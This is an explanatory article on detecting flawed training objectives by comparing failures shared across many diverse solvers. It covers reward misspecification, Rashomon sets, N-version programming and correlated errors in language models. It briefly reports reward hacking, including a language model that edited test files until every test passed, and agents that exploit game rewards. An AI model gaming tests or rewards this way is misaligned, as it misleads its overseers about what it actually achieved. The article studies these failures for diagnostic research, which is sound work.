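# Using failures shared across diverse policies to locate flaws in the objective

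## What it can mean when every solver fails the same way

Developers train and test machine-learning systems against scores, but a score can be a poor measure of what its designers wanted. One way to find such faults is to compare many systems that worked towards the same score. If systems with different designs, training and skill all fail in the same way, the score may be at fault, because it is one of the few things they share. This method has no single founding paper and draws on separate lines of work: underspecification in machine learning, Rashomon sets (the many models that do about equally well on one problem), ensembles of reward models (networks that predict human ratings), multiversion software (several teams writing the same program independently), benchmark auditing, and red teaming (deliberately searching for a system's failures).

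OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a faulty score. An agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Most people who play the game try to finish the race, preferably first, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. It scored higher than is possible by finishing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

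Suppose ten agents had circled in CoastRunners instead of one, each with a different algorithm, network size and random starting point. The scoring would be at fault, because circling earns more points than finishing the race. But the shared failure alone would not prove this. All ten agents might steer too badly to complete the course, or they might all derive from one network that already circled.

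### Terms

A *solver* is any trained policy, model or independent attempt at a solution whose behaviour is compared with that of others, such as the CoastRunners agent. The *objective* is whatever people train or grade the solver against, such as the game's points, a learned reward model, a test suite, an answer key or a written set of rules. The *intended outcome* is what the people who set the objective wanted, which in CoastRunners was a finished race. A *shared failure* is the same undesirable result, or the same failing grade, from all or nearly all of the solvers compared.

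An objective is *misspecified* when it scores an undesirable result above the intended outcome, as CoastRunners does with the lagoon, or when it rejects results that meet the intention. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the word more loosely, for any mismatch between the rewards and the designer's preferences. The narrower sense is better for comparing solvers because it identifies which result scores higher.

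An objective is *underspecified* when good and bad solvers satisfy it equally well, so it does not determine which of them training produces. One example is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which adapts the CoastRunners problem to a small grid. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows. The boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 points from the arrows, a net gain of 4, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off a single arrow cell takes two steps and nets 1 point, which is also half a point per step. The two strategies therefore tie on the grid, whereas in the original game circling scores higher than racing.

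A *capability failure* happens because the solver could not find or carry out a better-scoring behaviour. An example is a boat that runs aground at the first bend when finishing would have scored higher.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score under the written objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a case in which the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a file of tests until every test passed. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that name for much the same thing and compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the mark. The flaw can also lie in the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, distinguish flawed rewards from environments that leave a loophole open, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.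 They think the CoastRunners agent probably would not have circled forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently.

Almost any objective can be hacked in principle. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. They proved that, across all possible randomised policies, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, which makes it useless as a guide. It is therefore more useful to ask whether and why solvers reach a loophole than whether one exists.

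*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. An agent that always found its coin at the right-hand edge of the screen may learn to move right, and then run past a coin on the left. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from incompetence. One of their agents misgeneralised when it kept following a misleading guide and collecting penalties, but was incompetent when its view was turned upside down and it got stuck. More capability may not help, and Ngo and colleagues point out that it can do harm, since a better planner with the wrong goal gets further towards it.

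### Two forms of shared failure

A *high-scoring failure* is a bad result that the objective scores highly, as in the lagoon example. The objective can also give low scores to acceptable results, so that solvers that did the job count as failures. This is a *wrongful rejection*.

In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) ran three AI agents through 41 families of electrical engineering tasks and found a clear case of the grader rejecting a correct answer. The task asked which section of a power network had a fault. All three agents named the same section, and both the fault indicators and the customers' complaints supported them. The grader's answer was a different section, because an off-by-one error in its code placed a fault current at a point where none would flow. The benchmark's self-checks had missed the error because the reference solution used the same function as the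 grader, so the two agreed.

Trashchenkov drew on cases like this for the closest thing to a published statement of the method. When every agent fails a task in the same way, he recommends suspecting the task or the grader first, then inspecting them to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. He calls the pattern "a suspicion, not a verdict", and says the rule works only while the agents are strong enough that honest failures are rare. On tasks at the edge of their ability, unanimous failure is no longer clear evidence of a flaw in the specification.

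The two forms also affect scores differently. A wrongful rejection immediately produces failing scores across the solvers, but so does a task that is merely hard. A high-scoring failure produces excellent scores, so people discover it only when they watch what the policy does.

### Five causes

Five things can produce a shared failure: a misspecified objective, an underspecified objective, a limit on what the solvers can do, a common cause, and a mistaken judgement that the result was a failure. A *common cause* is something the solvers share other than the objective, such as training data, ancestry or communication.

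How a shared failure varies with capability is often the best first clue to whether the objective is at fault. If the objective rewards a bad result, better solvers should find that result more reliably. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' model size, training time, action resolution and observation noise. The more capable agents often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply past a threshold. So a group of weak solvers can behave well under a bad objective because none of them has found the exploit yet.

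A capability limit should show the reverse trend, with failures becoming less common as solvers improve. In practice, people confuse capability limits with flawed objectives. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins, or "ascends", by fetching an amulet from the depths and carrying it out. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest with 483 registered entrants, whose agents ranged from hand-coded bots to neural networks and hybrids. None came close to ascending, and some deliberately stayed in the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters are safer but often starve. Dharna and colleagues blame the in-game score, which rewards killing monsters near the surface.

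That is at most half of the explanation. The contest ranked agents by ascensions first and used the score only to break ties. Even on score alone, human runs that ascend average 6.98 million points, while the winning agent's median was 5,300. The objective strongly favoured ascending, but the agents weren't capable of it. Among the things they could do, staying near the surface scored well, so the score helped determine how they failed.

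Common causes are harder to see from outside because solvers that look independent may not be. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differ.

The observer may also be wrong to call the shared behavior a failure. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where every player learns to use the third or fourth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now regard it as reasonable. If ten Go programs had all played it, a teacher marking their games might have wrongly recorded it as a mistake they shared.

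Each cause tends to leave its own pattern:

| Cause | Who fails | Score under the objective | As solvers become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective, high-scoring failure | All that can find the exploit | High | Worse |
| Misspecified objective, wrongful rejection | All, often with the same answer | Low | No better |
| Underspecified objective | Some, at the same score as those that succeed | High | No steady trend |
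| Capability limit | All below some level of skill, often in different ways | Low | Better |
| Common cause | All that share it; outsiders may escape | High or low | May persist or grow |
| Mistaken judgement | All, or only the strongest | Usually high | More frequent |

These readings are provisional, and the later steps of the procedure test them. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, for example, all three agents missed one storage-scheduling task in the same way. This fits the row for wrongful rejection, but he checked the specification and found it sound, and the failure came from a gap the agents shared.

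### Converging and diverging

The most useful contrast in the table is between an underspecified objective, where solvers with equally good scores should behave differently, and a misspecified one, where they should converge on the bad result.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for ordinary prediction models. One of its examples of a built-in conflict is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, a network that ignored it would have scored worse on those photographs, so ten networks trained on them should all learn to use it. But D'Amour and colleagues found that many failures vary from model to model. In computer vision, medical imaging, language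 processing and health records, they trained models that scored alike on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not constrain. The models performed differently on these tests, sometimes when they differed only in their random seed. This variation, more than any general drop in performance, showed that the failures came from underspecification.

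If every solver fails the same way, the objective may favour the failure, or the learning procedure may just reach it before the intended outcome. Mixed results are more reliable evidence. If some solvers fail and others reach the intended outcome, all with the best attainable score, then the objective does not force the failure.

The miniature boat race shows the second possibility. Leike and colleagues trained two quite different algorithms on it, with 20 random seeds each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth on the track instead of racing. This is the closest real case to the ten imagined boats. Driving laps earns just as much visible reward as moving back and forth, but an observer who knew only the result would call the reward misspecified. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026)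 reports the same behavior in a third algorithm. Its experiment needed ten policies that drive laps properly, so the researchers trained them on the hidden score for net progress, because a policy trained on the visible reward alone finds the exploit by itself.

Language models do the same on this grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) first tested models with no training on the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps, while GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells. They then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and all four converged on the loop. The two larger ones ended with a visible reward of about 22 and almost no progress, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24.07 by driving laps, so looping earned no more than racing. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to exploration, because the models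 found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. Since the four models came from one family and were trained with one algorithm, their agreement is stronger evidence about that shared background than about the reward.

An investigator first checks that the result really is undesirable. The next step is to gather solvers that score about equally well but differ as much as possible in design and behaviour, and to work out how independent their errors are, since ten copies of one model provide little more evidence than one. The investigator then tests the objective directly by comparing the best score attainable with the failure to the best score attainable without it. If the failure scores higher, or if good results score poorly, the investigator finds the part of the objective responsible, repairs it, and runs the solvers again to see whether the failure is gone or has only changed form.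 The order is the same for hand-written rewards, learned reward models, tests and answer keys, and written rules, though the tools for each step differ a good deal.

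## Choosing solvers that score equally well in different ways

A boat that runs aground in CoastRunners gives little information about the scoring, because it collects few points. The solvers worth comparing do well under the objective, ideally in many different ways. Statisticians call the full collection of near-best solvers the Rashomon set.

### The Rashomon set

Let *J*(π) be the average score that a solver π earns under the objective, Π the class of solvers under consideration, and ε a tolerance that the investigator chooses. The Rashomon set contains every solver π in Π for which

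*J*(π) ≥ max *J* − ε,

where max *J* is the best score that any solver in Π attains.

When ε is zero, only solvers that tie for the best score belong to the set. In the miniature boat race, driving laps and stepping back and forth both qualify. In CoastRunners, no boat that races normally to the finish qualifies, because circling scores higher. Human players averaged about a sixth less than the circling agent, so if circling is the best strategy, a typical human run enters the set only when ε is at least about a sixth of the top score.

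Small changes in ε can greatly change how many solvers count as equally accurate. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four neural network architectures to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, each with three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights). Of the 66 possible pairs among these twelve combinations, none passed a statistical test of equal accuracy at a margin of 0.001, but 45 passed at 0.01, which is still less than 2 percent of the networks' average error.

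The choice of class matters too, because the best score is only the best within that class. None of the agents in the NetHack contest ascended, so a Rashomon set of the top agents contains only failures. If the class also includes human players who ascended, they score so much higher that all of those agents drop out of the set. An investigator should therefore fix the class before looking at the results and include some solvers that can reach the intended outcome.

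Breiman (2001) took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to one crime tell very different stories. His simplest example was a regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting regressions fit within 1 percent of the best but imply that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

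In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) formalized this observation by defining the set of all models in a prespecified class whose expected error is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. They wanted to know how much a good model has to rely on a given variable, such as a defendant's race in predicting reoffending. They measured reliance as the ratio of a model's error after scrambling the variable to its error before. They took the lowest and highest values over the set so that the range would describe the prediction problem rather than the one model an analyst happened to fit.

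### Equal scores, different behaviour

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in deep learning. One of their simplest illustrations is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average illness of *D* days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, a β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives the same growth as a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5. Two fits that match the early counts can therefore predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

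Their main experiments followed the same pattern with large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

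The 50 ResNet-50 networks also shared a failure. Their average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7 percent, so practically all of them did badly. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network with different pretraining, which averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated images and 86.2 percent on the ordinary ones. Comparing only ResNet-50 seeds would not have shown that a network can score well on ordinary images without a drop this large on pixelated ones.

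For language, they trained BERT from five pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On a sentence similarity test, the models' correlation with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations, measured as a correlation with US employment statistics, varied much more, from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, most clearly on a second task about pronouns, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed some of the variation.

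Researchers have only recently applied the idea to policies that act step by step, and they define it more narrowly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained networks from different seeds to imitate one expert policy. They then used a model checker, a program that computes every path a policy can take and its probability, to find the networks that behaved identically. Their Rashomon set consists of policies that act alike but differ internally, for instance in which inputs influence them most.

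Such policies fail in the same way wherever they act in the same way, so in that environment they count as one solver. They can still act differently in other environments. When Gross and colleagues changed the environment, combining the policies could work better than picking one at random, which would not happen if they all still acted alike. Gross and colleagues also note that different optimal policies for one objective usually do visit different states or take different actions, and comparing failures requires this kind of variety.

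### What "all" and "some" establish

Suppose an investigator could examine every solver in the Rashomon set. If all of them fail, the objective may be the cause, since no solver in the class scores this well without failing. But the class may instead be too weak, as in NetHack, or its members may fail for some other shared reason. If even one solver scores as well without failing, the objective does not force the failure and is underspecified on this point.

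Fisher and colleagues use the same logic when they measure the range of reliance on a variable across good models. The severity of a failure can be measured the same way across good solvers. If the lowest severity in that range still counts as a failure, every good solver fails.

A policy that seems to avoid the shared failure should also be tested on fresh trials, to check that its score holds up and that it reaches the intended outcome instead of failing in a new way. If it scores slightly below the best policies, the objective still rewards the failure more by that amount, and longer training may lead policies to exploit the difference. Even an exact tie doesn't make the objective safe to use, because training can keep producing the failure, as it did in the miniature boat race.

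*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to explanations of what models do, keeping only the conclusions on which all good models agree. In the paper's worked example, Laberge and colleagues generated 1,000 data points from a formula with four inputs. The first two inputs play symmetrical roles, and the last has no effect. They trained five small networks on the data, all of which predicted well, and measured how much each input contributed to one prediction.

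Four of the networks ranked the second input above the first, and one ranked the first above the second. Averaging the ranks puts the second input ahead, with a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1, although the formula treats the two alike. The network that ranked the first input higher had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no reason to discount it. Laberge and colleagues therefore make no claim about which of the two matters more, but they conclude that both matter more than the third input, because all five networks ranked them above it. Similarly, a failure shared by most policies is not enough to show that the objective requires it. If four boats loop and one drives laps for the same score, the objective does not require looping.

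When all the models disagree with the target, either the target or the models may be wrong. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, assume the target is wrong when no good model predicts a label. They treat these labels as outliers, flip them in the training data, and can then retrain the models. In effect, they treat the shared failure as a wrongful rejection, in which the answer key marks every solver's correct answer wrong.

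Jain, Wang and colleagues describe a case where that diagnosis would do harm in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025). They studied models used to decide who gets a scarce resource, such as a place in a healthcare programme. Flaws in the available data can make every near-optimal model rate some qualified people as poor candidates. Flipping those people's labels would copy the models' mistake into the data. Haghighat and colleagues concede that reconciling models that disagree does not directly address a bias the models all share. Someone has to check the disputed labels against independent evidence.

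### Ways to obtain variety

Each way of producing different solvers leaves something unchanged, and whatever it leaves unchanged could be the common cause of a failure.

| Source of variety | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Randomness in the last stage of training | Pretrained network, data, algorithm, architecture |
| Pretraining seed | Randomness from the start | Data, algorithm, architecture |
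| Training data | The examples a solver learns from | Algorithm, architecture, often the way people collected and labelled the data |
| Algorithm | Which of the possible solutions training reaches | Data, architecture |
| Architecture | Which solutions are easy to represent | Data, often the algorithm |
| Developer | Potentially everything above | Industry conventions, public data, popular pretrained models |
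| Diversity bonus or quality-diversity search | The pressure to behave differently | The network's limits, the chosen measure of difference |
| Direct search for an exception | What training aims at | The limits of the network and the search |

Changing the seed is the easiest option, but ten seeds of a large language model may behave much more like one solver than ten. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. The models first converged, then diverged sharply. Later in training the larger ones slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pretraining runs at several model sizes and reports that accuracy on four standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, except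 in two runs where the training loss had spiked. Models from different seeds could still differ under stress tests, as D'Amour and colleagues' models did despite agreeing on ordinary data.

Drawing several answers from one language model changes even less. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models wrote ten programs for each of a set of short Python exercises with incomplete instructions. Depending on the model, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the exercises. The samples agreed even though the instructions left the answer open, so such agreement is almost no evidence about the objective.

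Varying the training data can change a solver a lot. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. But in ordinary prediction the labelled data are part of the objective, so solvers trained on data from different places may have had different objectives. The investigator should score all of them on the same held-out data before treating them as equally good.

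In the share-price study, changing the optimiser usually changed the predictions more than changing the seed did. Cortesi and colleagues gave pairs of optimisers the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent of a typical forecast error. Share prices are noisy, and many models score about equally well at predicting them. Cortesi and colleagues note that in vision and language the choice of optimiser often changes the score as well, so equally good pairs should be harder to find in those fields.

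Models with different architectures can also reach similar scores using different information. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to data on loan defaults, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, and all had accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 percent. When the researchers scrambled the variable for the share of available credit that borrowers were using, the logistic regression's error rose by 23 percent, while a two-layer additive model of similar accuracy was unaffected. If both models made the same mistake, reliance on that variable could not fully explain it.

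Solvers from different developers may be less independent than they seem. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out that developers make many choices by convention, such as adopting a popular model or its usual settings without checking whether they suit the task. These habits make separately built models behave alike, which may partly explain why models from different providers make correlated errors.

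Training can also reward variety directly. The usual diversity bonus in reinforcement learning rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy under this bonus gives some probability to every action, including very bad ones. Many diversity methods can also rank a varied policy above one that earns more reward. Because the bonus changes the training objective, the investigator has to score the finished policy without it.

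Quality-diversity search groups solvers by some description of their behaviour, such as how much of the track a boat covers, and keeps the highest scorer in each group. This works well for finding exceptions if the description captures the difference that matters. If boats are grouped only by speed, a boat that loops quickly and one that laps the track quickly fall into the same group, and the search may discard the one that laps the track.

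All of these methods rely on the exception turning up. A direct search instead trains a solver to avoid the failure, or to achieve a separate measure of the intended outcome, and then scores it under the original objective. The ten lap-driving policies for the miniature boat race came from this kind of search. One such policy is better evidence about whether an exception exists than any number of additional policies that loop.

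### Why a sample can miss the exception

If 5 percent of training runs produce a solver that avoids the failure, ten independent runs have about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of producing no such solver. With fifty runs, the chance falls to about 8 percent, though it is higher if their errors are correlated.

Extra runs don't help if the training method never reaches the exception, as happened in the miniature boat race. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe retraining as a conservative test. The objective is underspecified if the retrained models behave differently, but even if they behave alike, it may be underspecified in ways that the training method does not reveal.

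Jain and colleagues give a small example of how much a sample of models can leave out. Ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. If usefulness is measured by the number of qualified people chosen, the 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person are equally useful. Two models that each pick their five top-rated candidates can produce at most two of these 60 selections. In their healthcare case study, sampled models likewise missed many selections that were just as useful and less discriminatory.

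For some simple classes of model, researchers don't need to sample. Rudin and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists every small decision tree within a given tolerance of the best, so researchers can find any exception by going through the list. Laberge and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest values that a quantity can take across all the equally good models. When they allowed models of house prices an extra error of only 200 dollars, the predicted price of the cheapest house ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. No comparable method covers large neural networks, and Jain and colleagues consider a full list infeasible for such open-ended classes.

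*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) replaces sampling with elimination. The method starts with every candidate explanation of a system that fits the existing observations. It picks an experiment on which some candidates disagree, runs it on the real system, and discards the candidates that the result contradicts. When no permitted experiment separates the remaining candidates, they all agree with the real system on every permitted experiment. In the simplest version, the number of candidates doubles with each unobserved case, but the method has to account for all of them because checking only a sample would not guarantee this agreement.

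The guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the candidates at the start. When it was not, some certificates were worthless but looked sound, and 20 randomly chosen experiments exposed 69 percent of these. A search for exceptions has the same weakness, since it cannot find a solver outside the class it covers. The search should therefore include at least one solver built to reach the intended outcome, such as a hand-written policy or a human player, scored under the same objective as the rest.

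## Working out how strong the evidence is

How strongly a shared failure points to a flawed objective depends on how common flaws are and how often the same solvers would fail together if the objective were sound. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability that the objective is flawed.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 tasks, 50 have a flawed objective that makes every solver fail. On the other 950, each solver fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the other solvers. An investigator runs five solvers and picks out the tasks that all five fail.

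All five solvers fail all 50 flawed tasks. If each solver fails a sound task with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that all five fail it is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, which amounts to about two of the 950 sound tasks. So all five fail about 52 tasks, 50 of which are flawed. When all five fail a task, the probability that it is flawed therefore rises from 5 percent to about 96 percent.

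In general,

P(flaw | all *k* fail) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *q*),

where *p* is the probability of a flaw before anyone runs the solvers, and *q* is the chance that all *k* solvers fail on a sound task.

Now suppose the sound tasks differ in difficulty. Each solver fails 93 percent of the time on the hardest tenth and 23 percent of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is still 30 percent, and the solvers still fail independently on any one task. But all five now fail on about 66 of the 95 hard tasks. Adding the 50 flawed tasks and the occasional easy one gives about 117 shared failures, so the probability that a shared failure comes from a flawed task is only about 43 percent.

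Adding solvers helps much less when difficulty varies:

| Solvers, all failing | Probability of a flaw, equal difficulty | Probability of a flaw, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 37% |
| 5 | 96% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 69% |

If four solvers have already failed a sound task, the task is probably hard. A fifth solver will then fail it 91 percent of the time, so its failure adds little evidence of a flaw. When sound tasks vary in difficulty, it takes about 52 failed solvers to reach the 96 percent probability of a flaw that five reach when sound tasks are equally difficult. If the hard tasks were impossible, and the easy ones slightly easier to keep the same average, no number of failed solvers could raise that probability above 34 percent.

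The result also depends on how common flawed tasks are. When tasks vary in difficulty, five shared failures on a task imply a 13 percent chance that it is flawed if 1 percent of all tasks are flawed, and a 78 percent chance if 20 percent are. An investigator can estimate the share of flawed tasks by checking a random sample by hand.

The example also assumes that a flaw makes every solver fail. This is true when the answer key rejects every correct answer, but if the flaw is an exploit, a weak solver may miss it. If each solver finds the exploit 80 percent of the time, all five find it about a third of the time, and the 43 percent falls to 20 percent.

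### Why independent solvers fail together

The mixed example is a small case of a model from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had proposed having separate teams each write a version of a safety-critical program, then having the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know when this would be safer than using one version.

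They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose versions would fail on input *x*. If *k* programmers are a random sample from this population, the chance that all their versions fail on *x* is θ(*x*)ᵏ. Over all the inputs that the program will meet, the chance is therefore

*q* = the average of θ(*x*)ᵏ.

For two solvers, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. In the mixed example, the square is 0.09 and the variance is 0.044, so two solvers fail together on 13.4 percent of sound tasks instead of 9 percent. Higher powers give the hardest tasks even more weight. With five solvers, 99 percent of the shared failures on sound tasks come from the hard tenth of those tasks.

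Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is the same for practically every input. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think this probably never happens. Even if the programmers never talked to each other or shared a textbook, their versions can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

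However, an input's difficulty depends on the method used. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which two teams must use different methods, which gives them different difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

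A new solver is valuable even if its failures on sound tasks have zero covariance with the others'. Suppose that five solvers have failed in the mixed example, and the investigator adds a sixth of a different kind, which fails on 30 percent of sound tasks whether or not the others find them hard. If it fails too, the probability of a flaw rises from 43 to 71 percent, slightly more than twenty solvers of the original kind would give. An investigator who can add only one more solver should therefore choose one with a new architecture or developer over one with a new seed.

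### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for an imaginary anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote alone and received 15 worked examples. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that a single set would not filter out the faults the programs shared.

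Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the number of such shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99 percent level.

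Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a disciplined development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that better practice would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

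Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail on the same inputs. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same input. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Better development practice might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had published no data on coincident failures to show this.

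All 27 students worked from the same specification, so it is an obvious possible cause of the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson thought that none of these faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in it. They had already rewritten it to address problems exposed by an earlier project. The faults they describe are mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but forgot one of the two. If Knight and Leveson are right, programs written from a sound specification had about ten times as many shared failures as independence predicts.

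But their judgement rested on a preliminary analysis, and according to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measures how much a shared specification contributes. Measuring it would require several specifications of the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that came close. It used two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent, which exposed faults in them before anyone wrote the programs. Another project used three specifications, but one person wrote them all, so they could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

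*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Of 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. More than half of these programs never failed on the million inputs. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

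The paper's abstract attributes many of these failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but its analysis of the code finds mostly programming errors. The most common error was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Those circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Only two of the specification's 15 conditions were ambiguous, and both were about how to compare angles, so clarifying them would not have fixed the most common error.

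### Correlated errors in language models

The same pattern appears across many programming problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They left out problems that almost all or almost none of the programs solved, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. About two thirds of the remaining pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was stronger on inputs at the edge of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size.

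Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much majority voting improved reliability. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27 percent when the same model wrote all three. Changing the prompt style, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution, barely changed how much the failures overlapped.

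Multiple-choice questions show whether models also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. On the 349-model leaderboard, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected from random choice.

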